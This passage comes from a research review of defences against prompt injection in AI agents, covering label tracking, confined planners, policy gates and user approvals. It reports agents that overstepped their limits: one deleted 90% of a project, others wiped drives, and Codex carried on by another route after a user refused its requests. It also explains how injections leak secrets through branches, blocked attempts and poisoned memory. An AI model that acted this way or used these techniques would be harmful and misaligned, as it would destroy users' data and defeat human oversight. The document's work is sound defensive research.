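Dongol's machine-checked verdicts from November 2026 cover copied secrets and secrets revealed by a program's choice of actions. The test is again whether an injection reveals anything that no message could get from an otherwise identical agent that never obeys injections. In each case below, the plan gives a quarantined model the user's private notes and an email from the attacker.

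| Labels | What the plan sends to the attacker | What the attacker sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's reply | Messages sent | Leaks |
| On data | The model's reply | Messages sent | Secure |
| On data | The model's reply | Messages sent and the contents of refused messages | Leaks |
| On data | 1 or 0, depending on the model's answer | Messages sent | Leaks |

Without labels, the reply can leak the notes by quoting them. Labels mark the reply as private, so the software refuses to send it. This protection holds whatever the quarantined model outputs, but it also blocks every legitimate reply. The notes can still leak if an error message or public log shows the attacker the refused reply, though showing only which tool the software refused is harmless.

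In the last case, the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants in the plan, so they pass the label check. The injection makes the model answer 1 only if the notes contain a particular value, so the attacker learns from the number whether they do. A well-meaning planner could easily write such a plan, for example to accept or decline an invitation.

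An agent can also count as "secure" and still leak a secret. Suppose an agent lets anyone submit one guess at a PIN and says whether it is right. An injection then makes the agent send the whole PIN. The agent still counts as secure, because for any two PINs, some allowed guess would have told them apart. Dongol gives this kind of example and defines a stricter property that rules it out. The labelled agent in the table does not have this problem, since it sends the attacker nothing.

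Dongol's labels follow data but not conditions, as in CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which Dongol did not model, that labels values with the conditions that control them. The interpreter that Garby and colleagues studied does label conditions, but it changes a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. They show the resulting leak with a variant of an example that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. A program of this kind, with a secret balance and two variables that start out public, is:

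```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("stranger@example.com", "rich!")
```

| Condition | If the balance is high | If the balance is low |
|---|---|---|
| `balance > threshold` | `tmp` becomes false and secret | `tmp` stays true and public |
| `tmp` | The program skips the branch, so `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and stays public |
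| `rich` | The program sends the email | The program sends nothing |

The email goes out only if the balance is high, so its arrival reveals the secret. The value of `rich` depends on a secret condition, but the interpreter labels `rich` secret only when it runs `rich = False`, and it skips that line when the balance is high.

The interpreter can prevent this leak by stopping the program whenever a secret condition is about to change a public variable. If the balance is high, the program then stops at `tmp = False`, and no email goes out in either case. LLMbda applies the same rule to conversations. The rule also stops some harmless programs. CaMeL's planner reads no untrusted content, so it would write the leaking program only by accident or because of malicious text in the user's own request.

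Blocking a program can itself reveal a secret. When a policy blocks a program in CaMeL, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter can start another attempt. Whether the policy blocked the first attempt may depend on a secret, but CaMeL doesn't label that fact. Garby and colleagues point out that one blocked attempt reveals only one yes-or-no answer, but a loop can repeat the process until it has revealed the whole secret. Twenty such answers are enough to identify a balance in whole dollars up to about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer string.

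These mistakes occur at the edge of what the software tracks. Proofs about the interpreter rule them out inside LLMbda, but similar mistakes can occur anywhere data leaves the tracked part of a system and later returns. Dongol analyses an attack on ChatGPT, reported in 2024, in which a web page or document made the model save an instruction to its long-term memory. New conversations then loaded the instruction, which made ChatGPT display images whose web addresses contained the user's messages. In Dongol's model of the attack, the leak disappears if the software treats the memory as untrusted and withdraws the image and memory tools after loading it.

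### What the security scores count

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 144 banking pairs, running each pair three times with each of three models, for 1,296 runs. In 97 pairs, the structure of the plan generally stops the attack. In the other 47, the plan may already contain everything the attack needs, so any guarantee against the attack has to come from policies.

The researchers also reran CaMeL with two of the models. The table shows how many attacks each system resisted, excluding the CaMeL runs that did not finish.

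| System | Model | Resisted where the plan generally suffices (97 pairs) | Resisted where policies matter (47 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 291 of 291 | 139 of 141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
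| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |

Two attacks succeeded against Randori, a rate of about 0.15%. Both used the forged bill against GPT-5.2, a combination the researchers ran only three times. An attacker who knows that a user pays bills this way has a chance of success closer to two in three than to 0.15%. Without endorsement, the payment tool would have refused the forged bill's account number, but the researchers ran that version only with the other two models, which had resisted the attack even with endorsement.

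The scores are weak evidence about the policies. Two thirds of the pairs mostly test the structure of the plan. On the remaining third, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 resisted all 141 attacks even with its policies off, so something else stopped them, perhaps the model's own resistance to injections. With MiMo-v2.5, three attacks succeeded with policies off and none with them on. The worst-case test by Zhou and colleagues is more informative because it gives the model the attacker's text as its only instruction, which removes the model's own resistance.

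Perfect scores on a small benchmark also leave room for failures. Garby and colleagues ran each of 47 pairs three times and recorded resistance in all 141 runs. Because repeated runs of the same pair are not independent, the researchers base their uncertainty on the 47 pairs and calculate that the true resistance rate could be as low as 92.4%. That range applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark, whose text does not adapt to the defence.

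Some headline scores also depend on exclusions. CaMeL places the forged bill outside its threat model, and FIDES excludes two successful injections as beyond the scope of its policies. These exclusions are reasonable, since neither system promises to detect a forged bill or prevent an agent from quoting a review. But users can still lose money to a forged bill, so anyone claiming perfect security should list the excluded attacks and report how many attacks only the policies could have stopped.

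## What confinement costs in usefulness

A rule that blocks an attacker's payment can also block a payment the user wanted, and a plan written in advance can fail when something unexpected happens. Researchers measure these losses by giving the same tasks to confined and unconfined agents with no attacker present. The losses range from almost none to every task in a benchmark. Much of the variation depends on how much a task relies on content that the planner is not allowed to read.

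### Data-dependent tasks

A task is data-dependent if nobody can know its next steps until the agent has read untrusted content. In one task from AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the user asks, "How many appointments do I have today?" A planner can write the steps beforehand, because the agent only has to fetch today's entries, count them and report the number. If the user instead asks the agent to arrange whatever today's appointments require, one entry might call for a train ticket, another for a signed form and a third for nothing. As with the action items in Julia's email, the planner can't list these actions without reading the entries.

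Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning separate from untrusted data. A more capable planner does not remove the limitation, because it would still lack the information it needs.

Paying a bill from a file is an intermediate case. A fixed plan can include the payment, but a policy that requires trusted arguments will block it because the account number comes from the file. A design that only fixes the plan can pay the bill but cannot handle the appointments task, while one that also enforces policies may be unable to do either.

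In principle, an agent can do some tasks just as well under confinement. If a user asks it to invite Dora to Slack and types her address, the agent doesn't need to read any untrusted text. An agent that only has to report back to the user can read any amount of untrusted text, since no consequential action follows.

### The cost of enforcing policies

Garby and colleagues measured how much policies reduce usefulness on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with no attacks present. They ran each task three times with each model, for 48 runs per model. The table shows how many runs each system completed correctly.

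| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | Not tested | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | Not tested | 18 |
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Not tested | 30 | 26 |

When its policies were on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with either model. Randori, the agent written in LLMbda, completed about twice as many, even though its label checks are always on.

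Part of the difference comes from endorsement. Three of the 16 tasks ask the agent to read a file and then take a sensitive action based on it, which Randori can do only by endorsing the file's contents. The forged bill also succeeded through endorsement. When the researchers removed endorsement, Randori with MiMo-v2.5 completed five fewer runs, but still eight more than CaMeL. Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may account for some of those eight. On the other hand, CaMeL's planner writes Python, which models know well, while Randori's has to write in a language that no model had seen before.

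The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 64% for CaMeL's 37.5%, and from about 56% to 94% for Randori's 75% with GPT-5.2. These figures are stronger evidence that policies reduce usefulness than of the size of the reduction.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar fall on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using newer models. They compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA.

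| System | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 15 | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| ELBA, policies off | 18 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| ELBA, policies on | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Garby and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper, which reported a fall from 15 tasks to 8 for the same system under its old name, TypeGuard. CaMeL's strict and normal modes gave nearly identical results, so the extra labels that strict mode puts on conditions barely reduced usefulness here. ELBA does better than CaMeL but takes about three times as long to run, mainly because it queries a model again whenever it needs to respond to new data.

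### Flows that no secure policy would allow

Many of the lost tasks would fail under any policy that stopped the attacks, however well written. Slack tasks often involve reading a web page and then acting on it. When a model in ELBA reads a page, its privileges drop to those of the page's source. If the source is a stranger's website, the model can no longer message the user's colleagues or add people to the workspace.

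Labels cannot be used to distinguish a genuine address on a web page from one that an attacker has put there, just as they could not be used to identify the forged bill. A policy must therefore let the agent invite both addresses or neither. Zhou and colleagues concluded in the earlier version of their paper that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

Loosening the policy to allow these tasks would therefore also allow the attack. Alternatively, the planner can accept the risk for a particular value by endorsing it, or the user can accept it by approving the call, which gives the user more approvals to handle.

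*RTBAS* (2025), an earlier system for tracking labels, also did poorly on the Slack suite. Its two versions completed 33% and 22% of the tasks, less than half their average across AgentDojo, although both did better than simpler methods of tracking labels. The paper gives the same explanation, that Slack tasks often require an agent to act on the contents of untrusted websites.

### Writing a plan before seeing the screen

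Like policies, fixed plans can reduce usefulness, because a plan can fail in a situation the planner did not foresee. This problem is most severe for computer-use agents, which normally look at a new screenshot before every click.

Because Foerster and colleagues left out data-flow policies, their tests of a computer-use agent with a fixed plan measure only the cost of isolating the planner. Their method, NOVA, has the planner write a program made up of repeated rounds of three steps:

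1. **Observe.** The program has a quarantined model describe the screen, or it retrieves the text of the page.
2. **Verify.** A second quarantined call compares the description with a condition that the planner predicted, such as an open cookie notice. The program uses the verdict to choose a branch.
3. **Act.** The program has a quarantined model locate a button or text box, then clicks or types.

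When a user asks for the monthly weather forecast for Manchester, the planner has no information about whether a browser is open or which site it is showing. It writes a branch for each possibility, with fallbacks in case a search box is missing or a click has no effect. The researchers put routines that nearly every task needs, such as closing cookie notices, into the planner's standing instructions.

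The resulting plans are much longer than those CaMeL writes for AgentDojo. These are averages per plan:

| | AgentDojo | Computer use, generic instructions | Computer use, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt.

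The researchers tested the plans on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. They began with 60 tasks that UI-TARS, a small open-weight model for computer use, had solved without confinement. With generic instructions, the confined version solved 11 of the 60 (18.3%) within three attempts, mostly short jobs such as changing a font size. With NOVA, it solved 35 (58.3%). Much of the apparent loss from isolation was therefore due to poor planning instructions.

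Planning everything at once also uses fewer tokens than planning step by step. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unconfined agent. A FIDES version solved about as many of the 60 tasks in five attempts (40, against 39 for the CaMeL version) but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sends the planner the full history again at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also had to loosen FIDES to make it work. A planner that receives none of the results cannot choose between branches, so they let it receive yes-or-no answers. Enough of these answers could reveal everything on the screen, so they capped each task at 70 function calls and each stored value at five uses.

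### Attempts and task selection

The computer-use study's headline claim is that confined agents retain up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 109 tasks without confinement. With confinement, it solved 62 of those 109 (56.9%) in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28.4%) on a single attempt.

| Attempts | UI-TARS with NOVA, 60 tasks it had solved unconfined | Claude with NOVA, 109 tasks it had solved unconfined | UI-TARS with NOVA, all 339 tasks with automatic scoring |
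|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 (41.7%) | 31 (28.4%) | 51 (15.0%) |
| 3 | 35 (58.3%) | 57 (52.3%) | 77 (22.7%) |
| 5 | 39 (65.0%) | 62 (56.9%) | Not tested |

Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt and that the failed ones do no harm. Both assumptions are reasonable for changing a font but not for sending an email. Foerster and colleagues describe the measure as an upper bound and suggest developing software that picks the best of several plans.

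The choice of tasks biases the comparison in both directions. The unconfined Claude had only 15 steps per task and solved 37.7% of the benchmark, against a published 58.1% with 50 steps. The 109 tasks it solved therefore probably tend to be short, which makes them easier to plan in advance. But the unconfined agent solved some of them partly by luck and would fail some of those on a second try, so comparing one confined attempt with a baseline of 100% is somewhat unfair to the confined agent.

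The study also reports that confinement improved the performance of small models by up to 19%. This matches UI-TARS's rise from 24.4% to 29.0% across the whole benchmark, but the 24.4% score allows one attempt per task and the 29.0% score allows three. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. On one attempt at the remaining 339 tasks, the confined version solved 51 and the unconfined version solved 60. That is a modest loss, but the confined version also relied on a frontier model to write its plans.

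### Longer tasks

AgentDojo's tasks are short, so they give little information about confinement in longer work. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on tasks from three usefulness benchmarks built by other researchers. AppWorld simulates a personal assistant with nine consumer apps, VitaBench simulates customer service, and Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line.

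The table compares average scores without attacks for CaMeL and DRIFT, a less strict design. DRIFT also writes a plan and a table of permissions before reading any data, but its agent then reads results as it works and can request calls outside the plan. DRIFT allows those calls if they are read-only, and a second model decides whether to allow the rest.

| Benchmark | Average tool calls per task | No defence | DRIFT | CaMeL |
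|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.5 | 82.5% | 70.5% | 33.7% |
| VitaBench | 22.2 | 96.0% | 83.7% | Could not run |
| Terminal-Bench | 16.0 | 82.2% | 68.9% | 0.0% |

CaMeL ran with no security policy, so its losses in usefulness come from its planning structure and from any problems in adapting it to these benchmarks. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. DRIFT kept most of the usefulness but gives no security guarantee. On AppWorld, 22.9% of attacks succeeded against DRIFT, compared with 50.0% against the undefended agent.

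Terminal-Bench shows why a fixed plan can fail completely. In one task, the agent must repair a statistical model whose training does not converge. The undefended agent read the source code, ran experiments and then rewrote the file. The result of each experiment determined what to try next, so the task is data-dependent even though no outsider gives the agent instructions. VitaBench has a related difficulty because a simulated customer keeps replying during the task, and CaMeL could not work with that simulator.

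These scores probably overstate how much usefulness a well-built system would lose. Wang and colleagues ran each test once, mainly with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger planner might do better. The score of zero on a set that includes easy tasks may also be because CaMeL's software is poorly suited to a benchmark whose only tool is a command line. Even so, a system that does well on AgentDojo can do badly on longer work.

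### Recovering after a refusal

Long tasks are also hard for systems that plan one step at a time and rely on labels, because one look at a public web page may block every later change to a company database, even if the page was harmless. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that an agent cannot clear a block of this kind by reading more. Their system instead responds to a refused call with a list of permitted ways forward. There are four kinds:

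- The agent can complete a missing prerequisite, such as a check that must come before a release.
- A designated authority can approve that exact call once. The authority may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and its approval changes no labels.
- Software that the developers have approved can transform the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent can do the risky reading in a temporary copy of the conversation, called a child branch, which the software later discards.

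A customer-support agent might use two of these in one task. It has to read a public issue tracker and then update an internal database. It opens a child branch that can return only a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The child reads the page, returns those values and closes, so the page's text never enters the main conversation. Later the agent tries to refund a customer. The software blocks the refund and returns a message that a manager must approve it, and the agent obtains an approval that covers only this refund.

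A malicious page can still make the child return the wrong severity level, so the developers have to decide in advance whether to trust such values. The child also starts with the main conversation's labels, because otherwise the agent could use the child to remove the labels from secrets.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested the system on 20 multi-step office scenarios, with 200 runs per model. It completed 176 to 180 runs with each model, and no attack succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the suggested ways forward. Attacks still failed in both reduced versions, so the recovery methods made the system more useful, but blocking alone was enough to stop the attacks.

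On a second benchmark, designed by other researchers, the system completed 64% to 77% of runs, again with no successful attacks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and ordinary prompts, one configuration of FIDES completed ten more of the 120 runs than the system did, because its policy left the path from the agent's memory to the user unchecked. Attackers exploited that path in other runs.

Kravchenko and colleagues built the office scenarios themselves, and the FIDES policies they wrote for comparison lacked some of the rules that the scenarios test. The two reduced versions are therefore better evidence than the comparison with FIDES. The researchers left out AgentDojo partly because its tasks typically end once the agent has acted on what it read. Losing access to tools at that point doesn't stop the agent from finishing its task, so AgentDojo understates how much persistent labels reduce an agent's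 usefulness.

### Flexibility and planning ability

Foerster and colleagues argue that computer tasks depend less on live observation than people assume, and that results depend mainly on the planner. They are responding to critics who say fixed plans remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. Changing the model that reads the screen barely affected the number of tasks solved in five attempts (39, 40 and 41 out of 60). Changing the planner had a larger effect. Among nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved the most with 12, followed by Grok-4 with 10. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no robust strategy for navigating a complicated program. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect better models to make confined agents more useful without weakening their security.

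In one of their examples, a user wants to browse the natural products section of drugs.com, but the starting page has no button for it. An agent has to search the site, open a general page about medications and find the right category there. A planner can write this search procedure in advance, even though the agent has to explore the site to carry it out. The planner tended to leave the site for other familiar databases, so the researchers added instructions to keep exploring the current one. They developed their planning method by studying successful plans on OSWorld and tested it on the same benchmark, so it may work less well elsewhere.

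The reply is convincing where the planner is uncertain about its surroundings, because a good planner can list the likely states of a screen. It does not work for a request to arrange whatever today's appointments require, because a calendar could contain too many different things for the planner to list. Foerster and colleagues accept this and note that many OSWorld tasks are not data-dependent, which makes the benchmark a weak test of the objection.

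Better planning also does little to recover the tasks that policies block. With policies on, CaMeL completed 18 banking runs with each of two quite different models, and between four and six Slack tasks with each of four models. Those models could do most of the same tasks with the policies off. A rule about where data came from stopped them, and the same rule would apply to a more able model.

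## Rules and approvals: the burden on people

When a rule blocks an action that the user wanted, the software can request a person's approval instead of abandoning the task. This recovers many of the lost tasks, but people have to spend time writing the rules and reviewing the requests. Whether confinement adds to human work depends on which agent it replaces. It adds work if the earlier agent never requested approval. But many agents, especially those that write software, request approval before most consequential actions by default, and an agent with labels can do so far less often.

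### Who writes and maintains the rules

In CaMeL and FIDES, developers write one set of policies for all users. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point out that one policy rarely suits everyone. A rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would obstruct a user who books through a specialist travel service, and would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share them. Letting users set their own rules solves this problem but gives them more work.

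*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries (such as which folders an agent may open), 15 ask for approval during a task, and 14 accept written policies. None lets users label data as trusted or untrusted. Wang and colleagues think this is because people don't naturally view data that way.

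Many of the written policies are weaker than they sound because no code enforces them. Products such as Claude Code and Cursor read instructions in ordinary English from a file in the user's project and rely on the agent's own model to follow them. A model that obeys a prompt injection can ignore those instructions.

Rules that code can enforce are harder to write. A model can draft them, but Wang and colleagues cite a test in which the drafts covered only 71% of the necessary constraints. If the software allows anything the rules don't forbid, a missing rule lets an unsafe action through. If it refuses anything the rules don't permit, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, a missing rule causes another refusal or request for approval.

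Rules also need upkeep. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six coding agents, five of which come with 10 to about 150 rules for filtering the commands they run. The 120 rules in Codex take up 4,700 lines of code. Such lists are never complete, because a rule against the usual command for deleting a file does not stop a short program from deleting it.

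Permissions also tend to grow. Each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to narrow it again. Rules that are too strict can also lead users to loosen an agent's limits. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off the tool's deletion protection so that the agent could delete some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

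### Rules that users write themselves

Rules could save users work by settling decisions in advance. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that tested whether they do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of these. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the request. The agent took these extra steps on its own initiative, with no attacker involved.

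One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model reviewed each action beforehand and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. The third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
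| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Extra actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest extra actions, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 were allowed by an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked. Every action involving private information was extra, so "never" would have blocked only extra actions in that category, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it.

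The rules reduced the number of requests, but they did not reliably save time. The estimated saving over approving every action was 13 seconds, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The saving should grow over a longer period, because users write the rules only once.

Yan cannot explain why the third group approved so many extra actions. A selection effect may account for part of the difference, since people who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it. That effect cannot explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable. The participants did not have their own money or data at stake, and their four categories were very broad. Choosing "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride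 the user wanted, while choosing "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass as well. A narrower rule, such as a spending cap or a list of known recipients, might have been easier to commit to.

Participants in all three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor test of a permission system. The preferences they stated before the simulated day began were not a reliable guide either. In 56 cases, the agent asked about an action for which the participant had earlier answered "never", and the participant approved it in 24 of them.

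### What a policy gate blocks and what it costs

Once someone has written the rules, ordinary code can enforce them. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system around the old accounting principle that whoever proposes a sensitive operation should not also approve it. A planner proposes an action. A gate, made of ordinary code and a file of 17 rules, allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate allows, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards.

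Jing tested several versions on 117 dangerous commands, each disguised to get past simple checks.

| Version | Dangerous commands permitted |
|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of each command | 43.6% |
| The full gate | 30.8% |
| The full gate inside a sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox limits which files a program can change, and here the operating system enforces those limits. The last improvement therefore came from a general restriction, not from the policy rules. The 7.7% is partly an estimate, because Jing simulated the sandbox for the full benchmark. In a trial with the real sandbox, 5 of 66 commands (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because the simulation had not predicted that any of those five would succeed.

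The full system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it did not permit changes in some folders where the gate did. Anyone who runs two sets of restrictions has to keep them consistent, and reading either set alone would not reveal a mismatch like this one.

For comparison, Jing instructed three models to require approval before any dangerous action and had them judge 150 cases five times each. Depending on the model, they permitted 90% to 100% of the disguised dangerous commands. These figures, like those for the gate, count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an unattended agent would approve its own request. A careful person would have stopped some of those commands, so the figures apply only to unattended agents.

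The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, repeated verdicts on the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The gate always gives the same verdict if the action, the rules and its records are unchanged, so a developer can learn how it will treat an action by testing it once, which is not possible with a model.

Approvals can fail after a person has made the right decision. An early version of the gate checked the description of an action but not the file that would run. In two of seven tests, a program changed after approval and deleted a decoy file. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and letting the executor use each approval only once.

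### Measuring approval load

To measure how much attention an agent needs, Kolluri and colleagues count the tool calls that its policies cannot clear. Suppose an agent attempts n tasks and completes those in the set S. Let τᵢ be its sequence of tool calls in task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of those calls that need a person's approval. Approval load, which they call "HITL load" for "human in the loop", is the total over the completed tasks:

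approval load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over every i in S

The second measure is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each:

TCR@k = |{ i ∈ S : v(τᵢ) ≤ k }| / n

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes the first with no approvals, the second with one and the third with four, and it fails the fourth after asking for approval six times. Its approval load is 5. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@4 is 75%. TCR@∞, which allows any number of approvals, is also 75%.

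Failed tasks don't count towards approval load because the agent often repeats a blocked call many times, and a real user would stop it. An agent can therefore lower its load by failing more tasks, so the load is only meaningful alongside the completion rate.

These measures affect how to interpret the losses in usefulness reported by other researchers. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared confined agents at TCR@0 with undefended agents at TCR@∞. A blocked call counted against the confined agent, while the undefended agent could take any action without approval. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask before consequential actions. If the undefended agent would have to do the same in real use, a fairer comparison gives both agents the same number of approvals.

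### Prudentia

Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to test Prudentia, an agent they built at Microsoft on top of FIDES. In FIDES, the planning model is not given the policies, so it may read untrusted text unnecessarily and have its next action blocked as a result. Prudentia's model is given each tool's policies and whether the conversation is still trusted. Before reading hidden text, it is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the text, which keeps the conversation trusted.

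The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, averaged over five runs with no attacks present.

| Agent | Approval load | Completed with no approvals (TCR@0) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels alone removed a third of the approvals without reducing the number of tasks completed. Hiding untrusted text, as FIDES does, removed many of the rest. Prudentia's extra planning made little difference to the load with this model, but with o4-mini it cut the load from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks with o4-mini (73.2% against 75.7%), but the difference is too small to explain the lower load.

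The absolute numbers are low because AgentDojo's tasks are short. Even the basic agent needed only about one approval for every two tasks. Wang and colleagues say that in real programming work, a single request to reorganise code can require dozens of approvals.

On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, a basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. Prudentia needed none, and no attack succeeded against it. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the user only ever asked the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, and the agent could do both without reading anything a stranger had written.

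### One endorsement in place of ten approvals

Prudentia's option to ask for endorsement helps most with data-dependent tasks. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can carry out the whole list after one interruption.

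Endorsement replaces m approvals by the user with one decision, where m is the number of consequential actions that follow the reading. It is therefore wasteful if the agent only has to summarise the email, because the user would otherwise have nothing to approve. Prudentia's model has to choose whether to use endorsement before it reads the text, so it must estimate m from the user's request.

Endorsing the email replaces ten decisions about specific actions with one decision about a document, but that decision requires more care than any of the ten. Approval load does not measure this extra care. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item that pays a stranger. A user who approves each action gets a request to make that payment, but one who endorses the email has to spot the item in the text, because the trusted-action policy will not block the payment after the endorsement.

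Kolluri and colleagues accept a version of this argument when the data is private. They gave Prudentia no option to make such data less confidential in one step, because whether to share something depends on the situation, and separate approvals account for that better. The same reasoning seems to apply to a long email from an outsider.

In their work on approval load, Kolluri and colleagues also assume that users will approve every legitimate action and stop every action caused by an injection. They acknowledge that frequent requests make people careless, but leave the design of better requests to future work. They also note that policies can replace approval only as a defence against attacks. Even without an attacker, a model may misinterpret a request and delete the wrong file.

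### How people review in practice

Zhong and colleagues studied such mistakes by collecting 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports cover 158 incidents of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage. In some reports, an agent wiped a whole drive or deleted personal documents. Of the incidents and attacks whose outcome was known, 40% involved losses the user could not fully recover.

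Failures of human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had chosen to let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the user could not tell from the agent's request what would happen (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. Agents also wrap simple edits in long commands that few people could check at a glance.

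Prompt injection was a factor in only 21 reports, while a wrong action by the model was a factor in 130. Labels would have done little to prevent most of those mistakes. For an agent that works on files, cutting approval requests as much as Prudentia does would therefore remove some that protect users from the model's mistakes, the more common source of damage.

We cannot tell from these reports how often review works, because people rarely publish accounts of disasters they prevented. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. One interviewee thought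 reviewing defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse. Still, the answers suggest that people use their attention sensibly: 76.6% say they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. A design that asks for approval only in these cases would suit how people already behave.

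Salerno and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most requests from a working agent may deserve approval, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. But because refusals are rare, it is easy to stop reading the requests. Software that learns from past approvals could treat approvals given out of habit as preferences, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers against taking repeated approval as permission for the future.

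Refusing a request may not prevent the action either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A refusal that covers only one command leaves other ways to make the same change. If the software instead enforces a rule about the effect, such as no changes to a particular folder, it blocks all of them.

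### Undoing changes instead of approving them

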